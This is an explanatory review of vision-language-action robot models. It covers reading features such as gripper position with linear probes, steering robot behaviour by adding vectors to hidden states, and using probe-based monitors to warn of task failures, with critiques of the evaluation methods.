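# Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models with Linear Probes and Interventions

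## How vision-language-action models work, and what it means to observe or control a feature

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and outputs commands for an arm and its gripper. Engineers make one by taking a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on images and text from the web, and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. A single network with billions of parameters then does all the processing between camera and motor. Most of these models contain no map of the table or written plan that a person could inspect or correct.

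Researchers therefore ask whether a person can read a physical quantity, such as the height of the gripper, from the numbers that pass through such a network while it runs, and whether a small change to those numbers alters the robot's movement in the way the person wanted. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) introduced the terms *feature-observability* and *feature-controllability* for these two properties. They read features from four models and steered one of them, π0.5, on a real robot arm. They read a feature with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, with weights fitted on labelled examples. To steer the robot, they add a vector to those numbers, which is called a linear intervention.

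This approach is attractive because it requires no retraining. Training OpenVLA, one of the four models, took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, but it usually needs new demonstrations, which someone has to record.

### From camera image to movement

OpenVLA is the easiest of these models to follow. Its input is one 224-by-224-pixel image of the scene, plus the instruction. It runs the image through two pretrained vision encoders, DINOv2 for spatial detail and SigLIP for the meaning of what is in view (*OpenVLA*, 2024). Each encoder produces 256 vectors, one per image patch (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). The model concatenates the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector maps the result into the space of word vectors used by the language model, Llama 2. The image patches and the words then form a single sequence,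 and each position in it is called a token, whether it holds text or part of the image.

Llama 2 is a transformer, a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token, uses a process called attention to draw information from other tokens, and passes one new vector per token to the next layer. The vectors that leave a layer are its hidden state. Buurmeijer and colleagues write the hidden state after layer ℓ as a matrix X with N rows, one per token, and d columns. In *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the part of the model that handles images and text has 18 layers and a d of 2,048.

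A matrix with hundreds of rows is awkward to probe, so Buurmeijer and colleagues average the rows into one vector x of d numbers, called the pooled representation. They assume, as is common in work on language models, that the average keeps most of the information that matters. This assumption is somewhat doubtful for a robot. In OpenVLA, 256 tokens come from the image and perhaps one or two dozen from a short instruction, so the average mostly reflects the image, and it blends the few patches that show the gripper with the many that show bare table. The model still computes its action from the full matrix, and Buurmeijer and colleagues do not claim that x alone determines it.

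OpenVLA outputs seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to turn it, and one for the gripper. Because a language model can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins, running from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data. If vertical steps ranged from 2 cm down to 2 cm up, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. The bins replace the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The model outputs its seven tokens one after another, software converts them into a movement, and the process repeats with a new camera image. This cycle runs about six times a second on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

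Most later models produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. π0 produces 50 actions at a time, but the robot carries out only some of them before the model runs again on new images. Black and colleagues had arms that take 20 commands a second execute 16 actions (0.8 seconds), and robots that take 50 commands a second execute 25 (0.5 seconds). Between runs, the robot moves in open loop, without using new images to adjust its actions. Across runs, the system works in closed loop, because each action changes the scene in the next set of images. According to *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025), chunks make motion more consistent over time and reduce the build-up of small errors. When a model uses chunks, steering it by changing the hidden state can affect the robot only when the model next runs.

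### Two ways of producing an action

OpenVLA is an autoregressive VLA, meaning it generates action tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. π0-FAST and Google's RT-2 are also autoregressive. Binning each coordinate at each time step into its own token works for slow robots. But a two-armed robot that receives 50 commands a second needs 700 tokens for one second of motion, and each token differs little from its counterpart one time step earlier because the arms hardly move in a fiftieth of a second.

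Pertsch and colleagues showed the consequence on a toy problem, in which a small transformer had to predict a smooth curve through four given points. As they sampled the same curve more finely, from 25 points up to 800, the prediction error rose steeply, until the network merely copied the first value. The curve was no harder to predict, but copying had become such a good guess for the next token that training had almost nothing left to correct.

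Their remedy, the FAST tokenizer, compresses the chunk before the model learns from it. It rescales each action dimension to run roughly from −1 to 1, then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of slow and fast waves and is also used in JPEG compression. After scaling and rounding, most of the waves' coefficients are zero. FAST lists the slow waves first and packs frequent combinations into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, which language models use for text. This reduces the 700 tokens to 53. A token in π0-FAST therefore describes part of the shape of a whole second of movement, whereas a token in OpenVLA specifies one coordinate of one step. Many more action codes have appeared since then, and *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews several that replace the fixed cosine transform with a code that a neural network learns from data.

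The hybrid models, π0 and π0.5, don't use action tokens when they move the robot. π0 combines a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with an action expert, a separate set of transformer weights with about 300 million parameters. The action expert attends to the vision-language model at each layer and generates continuous numbers by flow matching. In training, a recorded chunk of actions A is mixed with random noise ε of the same shape to form sA + (1 − s)ε, where s is a number between 0 and 1. The expert receives this mixture and the observation, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk. (Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their integration rule.) At run time, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, adding one tenth of its predicted direction at each step, to produce a chunk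 of 50 actions. Different starting noise can produce a different chunk from the same images.

Hybrids such as π0 generate actions faster. On an RTX 4090, π0 typically takes under 100 milliseconds to generate one second of motion, while π0-FAST takes about 750 because it has to run its full language backbone for each of 30 to 60 tokens. However, Pertsch and colleagues trained π0-FAST to match π0's performance with a fifth of the GPU hours.

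The models also differ in where joint readings enter, which affects what a probe result means. The version of OpenVLA that Buurmeijer and colleagues probed receives none. π0 feeds the joint angles to its action expert and blocks the image and word tokens from drawing on them. π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) converts the readings into text tokens that go in with the instruction. Buurmeijer and colleagues probe only the vision-language part, not the action expert. If a probe finds the gripper's height there in π0, the information came from the pictures. In π0.5, the prompt may already have contained the joint angles, which determine the height.

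The distinction between the designs has become less clear in training. π0.5 learned from FAST tokens for 280,000 steps before its developers added an action expert and trained for another 80,000. At run time, it writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement from that. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* replaces OpenVLA's token output with a small network that outputs continuous values. Octo, an older model, combines a small purpose-built transformer with a diffusion head, and diffusion is closely related to flow matching. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) places Octo in both categories. The practical test, used in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), is whether the model produces actions through discrete tokens or generates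 them directly from noise.

### Which models outsiders can probe

Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, which a commercial interface does not expose if it returns only finished movements. Researchers outside the company that developed the model therefore depend on open weights. OpenVLA was the first fully open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, and its developers released the weights, code and training data. Physical Intelligence, which develops the π models, has also published weights, and Buurmeijer and colleagues ran π0.5 on a single RTX 5090 card.

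Companies released several more vision-language-action models in 2026, according mostly to their own announcements. Spirit AI's *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026) announced the release of Spirit v1.5's weights and core evaluation code in January. X Square Robot (2026) followed in May with Wall-OSS-0.5, which trains on both action tokens and flow matching and uses flow matching to control the robot. The News International's *Robbyant unveils LingBot-VLA 2.0* (2026) reported that model's open-source release in July. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced open weights in November for a related system, a 27-billion-parameter network that predicts video and actions together and that its maker calls a world action model. The four models that Buurmeijer and colleagues probed date from 2024 and 2025. Whether the same probes and vectors would work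 on the newer releases is an open question.

### Test beds and scores

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, DROID and BridgeData V2. LIBERO is a simulator benchmark of household manipulation tasks, grouped into suites such as LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. DROID is a large dataset of demonstrations recorded on real arms "in the wild" at 15 commands a second. The name also refers to the standard single-arm platform used to record them. BridgeData V2 is another real-robot dataset, recorded at 5 commands a second.

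DROID is harder to learn than BridgeData V2, the other real-world dataset. OpenVLA's developers gave DROID a weight of 10% in their training mixture, but dropped it for the final third of training because the model's accuracy on its action tokens stayed low. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to binning actions at a higher command rate. Buurmeijer and colleagues probe the three π models on LIBERO and DROID but OpenVLA only on BridgeData V2, so any difference between OpenVLA's results and the others' may reflect the datasets as well as the models.

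Researchers usually score probes for continuous quantities with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared errors to the summed squared distances of the true values from their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data. The score depends on how much the quantity varies in the data. If gripper heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, an R² of 0.81 still leaves a typical error of more than 4 cm, and 0.99 leaves 1 cm. For yes-or-no quantities, such as whether the gripper is open, researchers report accuracy, and chance level is 50% in Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests.

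Steering can be evaluated by task success rate and constraint satisfaction, both measured over rollouts. A rollout is one full attempt at a task, and the task success rate is the share of rollouts that complete it. Some groups give partial credit instead; in the π0 evaluations, for example, a robot earns a point for each object it sorts correctly. Such scores are not directly comparable with success rates. Constraint satisfaction is the share of rollouts in which the chosen feature ends up in its target range. The two measures should be read together, because a robot that stands still would always satisfy the constraint "never lift the bowl above 10 cm" without ever completing the task.

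### History: features as directions

The expectation that a weighted sum can extract information from a hidden state comes from work on language. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace it to Mikolov and colleagues, who found in 2013 that relations between words show up as roughly constant differences between word vectors. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" resembles the difference between "king" and "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends this to the hidden states of large models and holds that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction, or a small set of directions, in the space of hidden states. Probing, which Alain and Bengio popularised in 2016, measures how far a hidden state extends along such a direction. Steering, which pushes the hidden state along the direction, spread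 through language-model research in 2023 with the work of Turner and colleagues and others. In 2025 Häon and colleagues steered VLAs by overwriting internal activations. Methods from language models do not automatically transfer to robots, because the language or the gender in a text is relatively static, while the height of a gripper changes as a result of the model's own output.

### The definitions

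A trajectory τ is the full list of inputs and actions in a rollout. Buurmeijer and colleagues define a feature as a map ξ that assigns each trajectory a value ξ(τ), which is one number or a short list of numbers. One example is the greatest height to which the arm lifts a bowl. Another is whether the arm took a mug by the handle, recorded as 1 or 0, and a person who watches the recording can supply that label.

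A feature is *observable at layer ℓ* if a single map f from some permitted class satisfies f(x) = ξ(τ) for every input, where x is the pooled representation at that layer. The map f is called the observer.

Controllability is defined relative to a target set C of feature values, for instance all lifts below 10 cm. A feature is *controllable to C at layer ℓ* if there is a single map g, again from a permitted class, such that, for every input, replacing the hidden state X with g(X) produces a trajectory whose feature value lies in C. The map g is called the controller. A feature can be controllable to one target and not to another, so a controller might exist for keeping lifts low even if none exists for forcing them high.

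The definitions require a single observer or controller to work for every input. If each input could have its own observer, one could choose a constant function that returns the right answer for that input, and every feature would be observable at every layer, including layers that contain no trace of it. If each input could have its own controller, success would show only that some disturbance produces the wanted behaviour, which one could find by luck. When one map works for all inputs, it shows that the layer arranges its information in a consistent way. The controller may still compute a different addition for each hidden state, as long as it uses the same rule for all of them.

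"Every input" refers to a particular collection of inputs, so a feature that is observable across ten simulated kitchen scenes may not be observable in an eleventh. Observability depends just as much on which class of observers is permitted. A large enough network could recover nearly anything the pixels contain, so its success would be little evidence of how the VLA organises the information. Buurmeijer and colleagues ask how small the classes of observers and interventions can be, and propose that linear observers and simple additions suffice.

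In practice neither property holds exactly, and the paper treats both as matters of degree. The accuracy of a fitted observer (high for robot states, lower for actions) is evidence of how observable a feature is, and the rate at which a controller lands in C is evidence of how controllable it is. For the hybrid models, exactness also fails in principle. If π0.5 grasps a mug by the handle under one draw of noise and by the rim under another, with identical images, then no function of the vision-language hidden state can predict the grasp without error, and the best possible probe could only give the probability of each grasp.

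Features also differ in how much of the trajectory they involve. An output-level feature, such as the vertical displacement the model commands or the state of the gripper, describes a single moment. Robot datasets already record these values, so labels are plentiful. A trajectory-level feature, such as the grasp the robot ends up using or the object it chooses, describes the whole rollout, so its label is available only after the rollout is over.

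Timing therefore limits both the observation and the control of trajectory-level features. Early in the rollout, the eventual grasp may not yet be distinguishable in the hidden state. Once the hand has closed, interventions cannot undo the choice. Such a feature tends to become easier to observe but harder to control over time, so useful steering has to happen after the feature becomes observable and before the choice is fixed.

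### What the comparison with Kalman leaves out

Both terms come from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman introduced them around 1960. He considered a system whose state z changes according to dz/dt = Az + Bu, where u represents the inputs an engineer chooses. The measured output is y = Cz (this C is a matrix, not a target set). The system is observable if a record of y over some period, together with the known inputs, determines the starting state. It is controllable if suitable inputs can drive any state to any other in finite time. If the state has n variables, the system is controllable exactly when the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B span all n dimensions. A matching test on C and A determines whether it is observable.

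Observability and controllability are independent. An engineer can set but not read the water level in a tank with a pump and no gauge, and the reverse is true of a tank with a gauge and no pump. Buurmeijer and colleagues cite Kalman for this independence, which also holds for VLAs, where a feature that a probe reads accurately may still not respond to steering.

Otherwise, the analogy with Kalman's theory is weak. Kalman's engineer infers the hidden state from the outputs, whereas a researcher with open weights can already read the whole hidden state and wants to know what behaviour it will lead to. Kalman's observer may also use a long record, while the VLA observer works from a single forward pass. Kalman's rank tests require matrices A, B and C, which aren't known for something like a mug on a table, so researchers have to fit probes and interventions to data and count how often they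 work. Controllability in Kalman's sense covers the entire state, but the VLA definition covers one feature and places no conditions on anything else. A controller that keeps the lift below 10 cm by making the robot drop the bowl satisfies that definition, so experimenters have to measure task success separately.

Jeong and colleagues add the missing dynamics. In their model, the physical state produces an observation, the network turns the observation into a representation, the policy draws an action sequence based on the representation, and that sequence moves the physical state according to a differential equation. Their probe predicts the value a quantity will have after a given action sequence, so its weights depend on that sequence. An ordinary probe, which reads the current value, is the special case in which nothing moves. Their steering direction may also change from state to state,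 because the same extra push has different effects when the hand is in free air and when it is against a drawer. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, a representation exists from which such probes can predict several quantities at once to any desired accuracy, but they do not assume that a trained VLA has learned that representation.

### Why robots are harder to steer than text generators

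A language model also takes its own output as input, so a bad sentence can make the next one worse. But its context contains the exact words it produced, and a user who dislikes a draft can delete it and ask again. A robot's output passes through motors, friction and contact before its effects appear in an image.

Small errors add up over successive commands. Suppose a steering vector raises the hand 1 mm too far with every command. A 50-hertz π0 robot executes 25 commands between two runs of the model, so the hand ends up 2.5 cm too high before the model can use a new camera image to correct it. The next run then starts from a position that unsteered rollouts may never have reached. If the researcher fitted the probe on unsteered rollouts, its readings are less trustworthy there, and their errors carry over into the next correction. The policy may also undo the intervention. If it has learned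 from demonstrations of recovery, it may lower the hand once new images show that it is too high, which is useful if the push was an error but not if it was deliberate.

Some errors cannot be offset by correct actions at other times. In one of Buurmeijer and colleagues' hardware tasks, a robot arm has to pick up a mug full of coffee, preferably by the handle, because grasping the rim puts a gripper finger in the liquid. A change to the hidden state can redirect the hand towards the handle while it is still approaching, but once the finger is in the coffee, even the best controller can only make the robot let go.

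## What linear probes recover about robot states and actions

A linear probe is the simplest candidate for the observer f. Researchers fit a separate probe for each feature at each layer without changing the robot model's weights.

### Fitting a probe

The training data are recorded frames. Frame i consists of the camera images, the instruction and a label yᵢ, such as the height of the gripper at that moment. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit their probes as follows:

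1. Run frame i through the frozen model up to layer ℓ and keep the hidden state.
2. Average its token vectors into the pooled representation xᵢ of d numbers.
3. Do the same for every training frame, which gives a list of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ).
4. Find the d weights w and the offset b for which w·xᵢ + b best matches the labels.

The observer f(x) = Wx + b reads several features at once, where each row of the matrix W is the weight vector for one feature.

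For a continuous feature, the best fit has the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)². For a yes-or-no feature, the logistic function first turns the weighted sum into a probability, pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·xᵢ + b))), and the best fit has the smallest cross-entropy, −Σ[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]. Confident mistakes increase this loss the most. If the gripper is open, a probe that gives "open" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.7.

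The squared-error problem has an exact solution. Let P be the matrix whose rows are the pooled representations, and subtract the mean from each column of P and from the labels y. Then w = (PᵀP + λI)⁻¹Pᵀy, which is ordinary least squares when λ is 0 and ridge regression when λ is positive. Ridge regression keeps the weights small and is necessary when there are fewer frames than dimensions, because without it many different w would fit the training data perfectly.

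Reading 14 features at all 18 layers of π0's vision-language part takes 252 linear probes with 2,049 parameters each. Together they have about half a million parameters, compared with the model's 3 billion.

### Fourteen quantities in four models

The 14 features are seven states and seven actions. The states are the gripper's x, y and z position, its roll, pitch and yaw, and its opening. The actions are the commanded changes in those seven quantities. Buurmeijer and colleagues treated the gripper's opening as either open or closed and the rest as continuous. They held out 10% of the data for testing and reported each feature's score at its best layer.

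The probes recovered position most accurately, with R² between 0.81 and 1.00 across models and datasets. A score that rounds to 1.00 means the typical error is at most 7% of the standard deviation. Scores for orientation ranged more widely, from 0.53 to 0.99. At 0.53, the typical error is 69% of the standard deviation, so the probe is only moderately better than always guessing the average.

The labels may be part of the reason orientation is hard to recover. Roll, pitch and yaw are angles that jump from 360° back to 0°, so two nearly identical poses can have labels almost a full turn apart. A linear probe cannot reproduce this jump unless the hidden state jumps too. Labels that vary smoothly with the pose, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, avoid this problem.

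Actions scored lower than states, which makes sense because a camera image shows where the gripper is but only partly indicates where the demonstrator was about to move it. Single-step movements are also small, so the same error lowers R² more. A 4 mm error gives an R² of 0.998 if positions vary by 10 cm, but only 0.36 if displacements per step vary by 5 mm.

The action scores also fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID. LIBERO has a small set of simulated scenes and noise-free records of every movement. In DROID, two people may move a real arm differently in the same scene, which limits how accurate any predictor can be, including the policy itself. The scores may have fallen only because the recorded actions are harder to predict, so the fall doesn't show that the π models represent actions less linearly on real robots.

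### Object relations in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA for simple true-or-false statements about objects. Of these, 224 described the scene, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate" or "bowl 1 is left of the ramekin", and 12 described the action, such as "the robot has grasped bowl 1" or "the robot should move towards the plate".

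Lu and colleagues tested their probes on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks in which the robot picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate. Using a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for this suite, they ran each task until they had five successful episodes, and wrote detector functions to label every frame from the simulator. They fitted one probe for scene statements and one for action statements at each of 33 levels (the input embedding and the 32 layers). Accuracy was above 0.90 at most levels.

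That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often each statement was true. Lu and colleagues discarded statements that held in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames, but a statement that holds in 5% of frames passes this filter, and a probe that always answers "false" would be right about it 95% of the time. They don't report this baseline. Probes on the input embedding offer a rough substitute, because a probe can always give the more common answer by adjusting its offset. These probes still did much worse than probes on later layers, so the later layers do seem to add something, although they may only be moving information between tokens.

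The scenes also varied little. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination was always the plate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made probing easier. They had expected scene statements to be clearest in early layers and action statements in later ones, and suggest that the easy data may have hidden such a pattern. They also connected the probes to DIARC, a symbolic reasoning system, to display the predicted statements while the robot worked, an early example of using probes for monitoring.

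### Predicting how the scene will change

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) argue that decoding the current scene is trivial because the model receives an image of it, so they tried to predict how the scene would change. Let eₜ be the average of the image-patch embeddings at step t. Their probe takes OpenVLA's pooled representation at step t and predicts the difference eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ, which describes how the image changes over the next k steps. Predicting eₜ₊ₖ itself would be too easy, since consecutive images are nearly the same.

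They used 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 steps in total, and probed layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The best R² on test data for each suite was:

| LIBERO suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The arm's movement is easier to predict over 30 steps than over one. Molinari and colleagues found that noise dominates the change over a single step, while over 30 steps the arm has moved far enough for the real change to be distinguishable from the noise. Increasing K, the number of steps ahead, past 30 brought no significant gain, and scores fell after about 100 steps.

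To check that the network adds information to the image embeddings, Molinari and colleagues fitted the same kinds of probe to the embeddings alone. The hidden layers gave higher scores in every suite and at every K, but the comparison somewhat favours them. Their score is the best result from several layers, two types of probe and two types of input, while the baseline is the better of only two probes. In 12 of the 16 cells above, the winning probe received the embeddings as well as the hidden state. The hidden layers therefore appear to add information, but part of the margin comes from having more candidates.

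The results also support the choice of a linear probe. It was significantly better than a small neural network in 13 of 48 comparisons at the 95% level, and the network was significantly better in none. Molinari and colleagues concede that the networks might have matched it with more than 400 episodes.

They conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. In LIBERO, the robot does much the same thing each time it attempts a task, so a hidden state that represents "the hand is above the bowl and about to descend" would be enough to predict the next 30 steps, even if nothing in the network represented what would happen if the hand moved left instead. Testing whether the network represents the effects of alternative actions would require a probe that takes a candidate action as input, like the one Jeong and colleagues propose.

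### When the robot's state is part of the input

A probe's high score for gripper position means little if the model was given that position as input. The robot's state can enter a model at several points. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) compares writing it into the prompt, adding it to the vision-language model's input as continuous tokens, and supplying it on the action side. The state vector in that study explicitly includes the gripper's position and orientation, so a probe that recovers them from a model with this vector in its prompt may only be recovering the input.

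Joint angles indicate the gripper's position less directly, because calculating it from them takes trigonometry. For a two-link arm, the gripper's height is L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂). This formula is close to linear over a small workspace, so even a linear probe fitted to the raw angles would do fairly well. For a π0.5 model with joint angles in its prompt, the useful measure is how much better a probe does on the hidden state than on the raw angles.

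*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of what images alone provide. It probes a different model, MolmoBot, whose vision-language part receives only images and text, while its action expert also receives the joint readings. In simulated houses left out of training, the probes recovered gripper position with an R² of 0.92 from the vision-language part and 0.998 from the action expert. For hand orientation, the scores were 0.31 and 0.87.

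Images are enough for a good estimate of the gripper's position, but in MolmoBot they give a poor estimate of its orientation. This makes OpenVLA's position scores more believable, since OpenVLA must also infer position from images. It also suggests that a high orientation score in a π model may depend heavily on joint readings, if the model received them.

The researchers then investigated where the model's information about the wrist angle came from. In the simulator, they turned the wrist joint through several full circles, far beyond its physical limit. After each circle, the images were the same as at the start, and only the joint reading had changed. The vision-language part's hidden state returned exactly to its starting point, but the action expert's did not. The action expert was therefore encoding the raw joint reading, which grows with each turn, so a probe fitted there would recover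 a sensor value that the robot already had.

### Testing on new frames, new episodes and new scenes

Buurmeijer and colleagues do not state whether they drew their held-out 10% by frame or by episode. This matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical; in DROID, they are a fifteenth of a second apart. With a random 10% of frames held out, 99% of the test frames in the middle of an episode have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. A probe with thousands of weights could then learn to identify individual episodes and roughly where the gripper was in each. The reported scores might therefore be too high, although MolmoBot's score of 0.92 in unseen houses makes it unlikely that position decoding is only an artefact of the split.

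Lu and colleagues split their data by episode, so neighbouring frames don't end up in both the training and test sets, but each test episode could still have the same layout as several training episodes. Molinari and colleagues trained on the first 70% of the data in time order, validated on the next 15% and tested on the last 15%. This keeps most test frames away from neighbouring training frames, but it doesn't guarantee that the test set contains new tasks or layouts.

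Even on new scenes, part of a probe's score can come from identifying the scene. In the MolmoBot study, a probe on the vision-language part predicted the target object's position with an R² of 0.75. But tables differ in height from house to house, so part of this score came from identifying the object's table. Subtracting each scene's average from both the true and predicted positions lowered the R² to 0.57, while the R² for the gripper stayed at 0.92.

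Features that change together cause a similar problem. During an ordinary pick-up, the gripper closes around the time it touches the object, so a probe for contact might be detecting a closed gripper or a late stage of the task. The researchers' probe recognised contact with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 65% for always giving the more common answer. To find out what it was detecting, they moved the object in the simulator so that it touched an open gripper too early or slipped out of a closed one. The probe still did well above chance. For position, they similarly combined ten arm poses with five object placements in each scene, so that the arm's position gave almost no information about the object's, and vice versa.

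Experiments like these are easy in a simulator but laborious on a real robot, so probe results from DROID or BridgeData V2 usually depend on whatever correlations the recordings contain. On DROID, the same researchers found R² values of 0.78 to 0.92 for gripper position and 0.52 to 0.69 for wrist orientation across MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5. The lower ends of these ranges are close to the values Buurmeijer and colleagues report.

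### Choosing a layer and checking the probe

Reporting only the best layer makes a score look better than it is, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high by chance. If 18 layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 0.01, the best score would be about 0.018 too high on average. The layers share the same test frames, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller. For position it hardly matters, but it could matter for small test sets like that of Lu and colleagues, which has a few episodes per task. The usual remedy is to choose the layer on a validation set and report its score on a separate test set.

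The best-layer score also doesn't show where in the network a feature becomes readable. In MolmoBot, probes could read the gripper's position from the first layer. The position of the target object within a scene became readable only after layer 12 and was clearest at layers 18 to 21. The network has to identify the target object from the instruction, which seems to take about a third of its depth. Steering with these probes also requires choosing a layer, and the best layer for height may not be the best for yaw.

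A probe may also do well because it is flexible, whatever the network has learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this in language models. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and checked how well a probe could learn those labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is little evidence of what the model has learned. A similar test for robots would assign each episode a random number and train the probe to predict it from single frames. A probe that recognises episodes would succeed if the data were split by frame, but could do no better than guessing if they were split by episode.

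Molinari and colleagues ran a similar test, refitting each of the 123 probes with a positive R² 100 times on shuffled labels. None of the refitted probes had any predictive ability. But shuffling individual frames also removes the labels' smoothness over time, so the test could not rule out accidental correlations between quantities that both drift slowly over an episode. Swapping labels between whole episodes would have been a stricter test.

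### What averaging over tokens can hide

Averaging the token vectors before applying a linear probe gives the same result as applying the probe to each token and averaging the readings: w·x = (1/N) Σⱼ w·Xⱼ, where x is the average of the N token vectors Xⱼ. A feature present in one of 280 tokens therefore contributes only 1/280 of its strength to the average. Larger weights can compensate for this, but they also amplify whatever the other 279 tokens contain in the same direction.

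In MolmoBot, averaging over all tokens could easily obscure the positions of both the target object and the gripper. Researchers found the target object's position on the instruction tokens and the final token, but little of it in the image patches at any layer. Even the gripper's position was clearest outside the image patches, on tokens such as the short labels that introduce each camera view.

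Buurmeijer and colleagues nevertheless read position very well from averaged vectors, so averaging seems to preserve information about robot states in their models. Averaging is more of a concern for objects. Molinari and colleagues list it as a limitation of their study because it prevents them from tracing a predicted change to a particular part of the image. A low score from a probe on averaged vectors is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. Fitting separate probes to the image, instruction and final tokens would be an easy way to check.

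## Using probes to follow task progress and warn of failure

A probe adds almost no computation, so it can run every time the policy runs. Its output is then a time series, and accuracy on individual frames is not enough to evaluate it. Successive readings are correlated, so 200 readings from one rollout contain far less information than 200 readings from different rollouts. Each reading also requires a decision about whether to raise an alarm, which creates many opportunities for error. The alarm also has to come while there is still time to act, and a probe can detect a failure accurately but too late to prevent it.

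Researchers measure lead time from the monitor's first alarm to the failure time, which is when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. Lead time depends partly on how often the policy runs. For example, a π0 robot that replans every half second gives the monitor only two readings a second.

### From score to alarm

*SAFE* (2025), the usual point of comparison, introduced a failure detector of the same name for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The detector takes the policy's last-layer hidden state eₜ at each step and outputs a failure score. In one version, a small neural network g followed by a logistic function σ gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total, sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)). The other version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. Both versions leave the policy frozen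 and run in less than a millisecond, though neither is a linear probe.

The simplest alarm rule is to fire when the score first exceeds a threshold. As an illustration, if a monitor wrongly fires on 1% of the steps in successful rollouts, and each rollout has 200 steps, there will be an average of two false alarms per rollout. If the errors were independent, only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of successful rollouts would finish without a false alarm, and the robot would stop needlessly in the other 87%. Reducing needless stops to 5% of successful rollouts would require a per-step false-alarm rate of about 0.026%, or one step in 3,900.

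If the same false alarms were correlated and came in runs of ten steps, there would be one run for every five rollouts, and about 18% of rollouts would contain one. A common remedy, used in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), is to wait until the score has stayed above the threshold for several frames. In the example, requiring two consecutive steps above the threshold would cut the share of rollouts with a false alarm to about 2% if errors were independent, but would hardly reduce it if they came in runs of ten. Waiting also shortens the lead time before a failure.

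Setting the threshold for whole rollouts from the start is safer. *SAFE* does this with functional conformal prediction, which uses the score curves of successful rollouts set aside for calibration to compute an upper limit that varies over time. A new successful rollout stays below this limit from start to finish with probability 1 − α, so with α at 0.05, at most 5% of successful rollouts should trigger an alarm. This guarantee holds only if the new rollouts statistically resemble the calibration rollouts. It also places no limit on missed failures, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

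*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector that looks for a threshold at which, with high probability, the false-alarm rate is at most α and the share of failures caught before the failure time is at least β. In every run where the procedure certified a threshold, it met both targets, while the baselines met both in 57–71% of runs.

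### Labels for training a failure detector

*SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even the early ones where the robot was doing fine. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this blurs the boundary the detector has to learn and makes its alarms too early or too late. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism. Labelling each step by hand is slow, so *FailureSpot* first trains the detector on warning signs in the actions, such as inconsistent successive action chunks or an arm that hardly moves. People then label only the rollouts on which the detector is least certain.

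Training on steps after the failure causes a different problem, because the detector learns to recognise a dropped object instead of signs that the robot is about to drop one. Podolinsky and colleagues compared four labelling schemes and found that training on the steps before the failure worked best for early detection, improving it by up to 30% over the strongest learned baseline at matched false-alarm rates.

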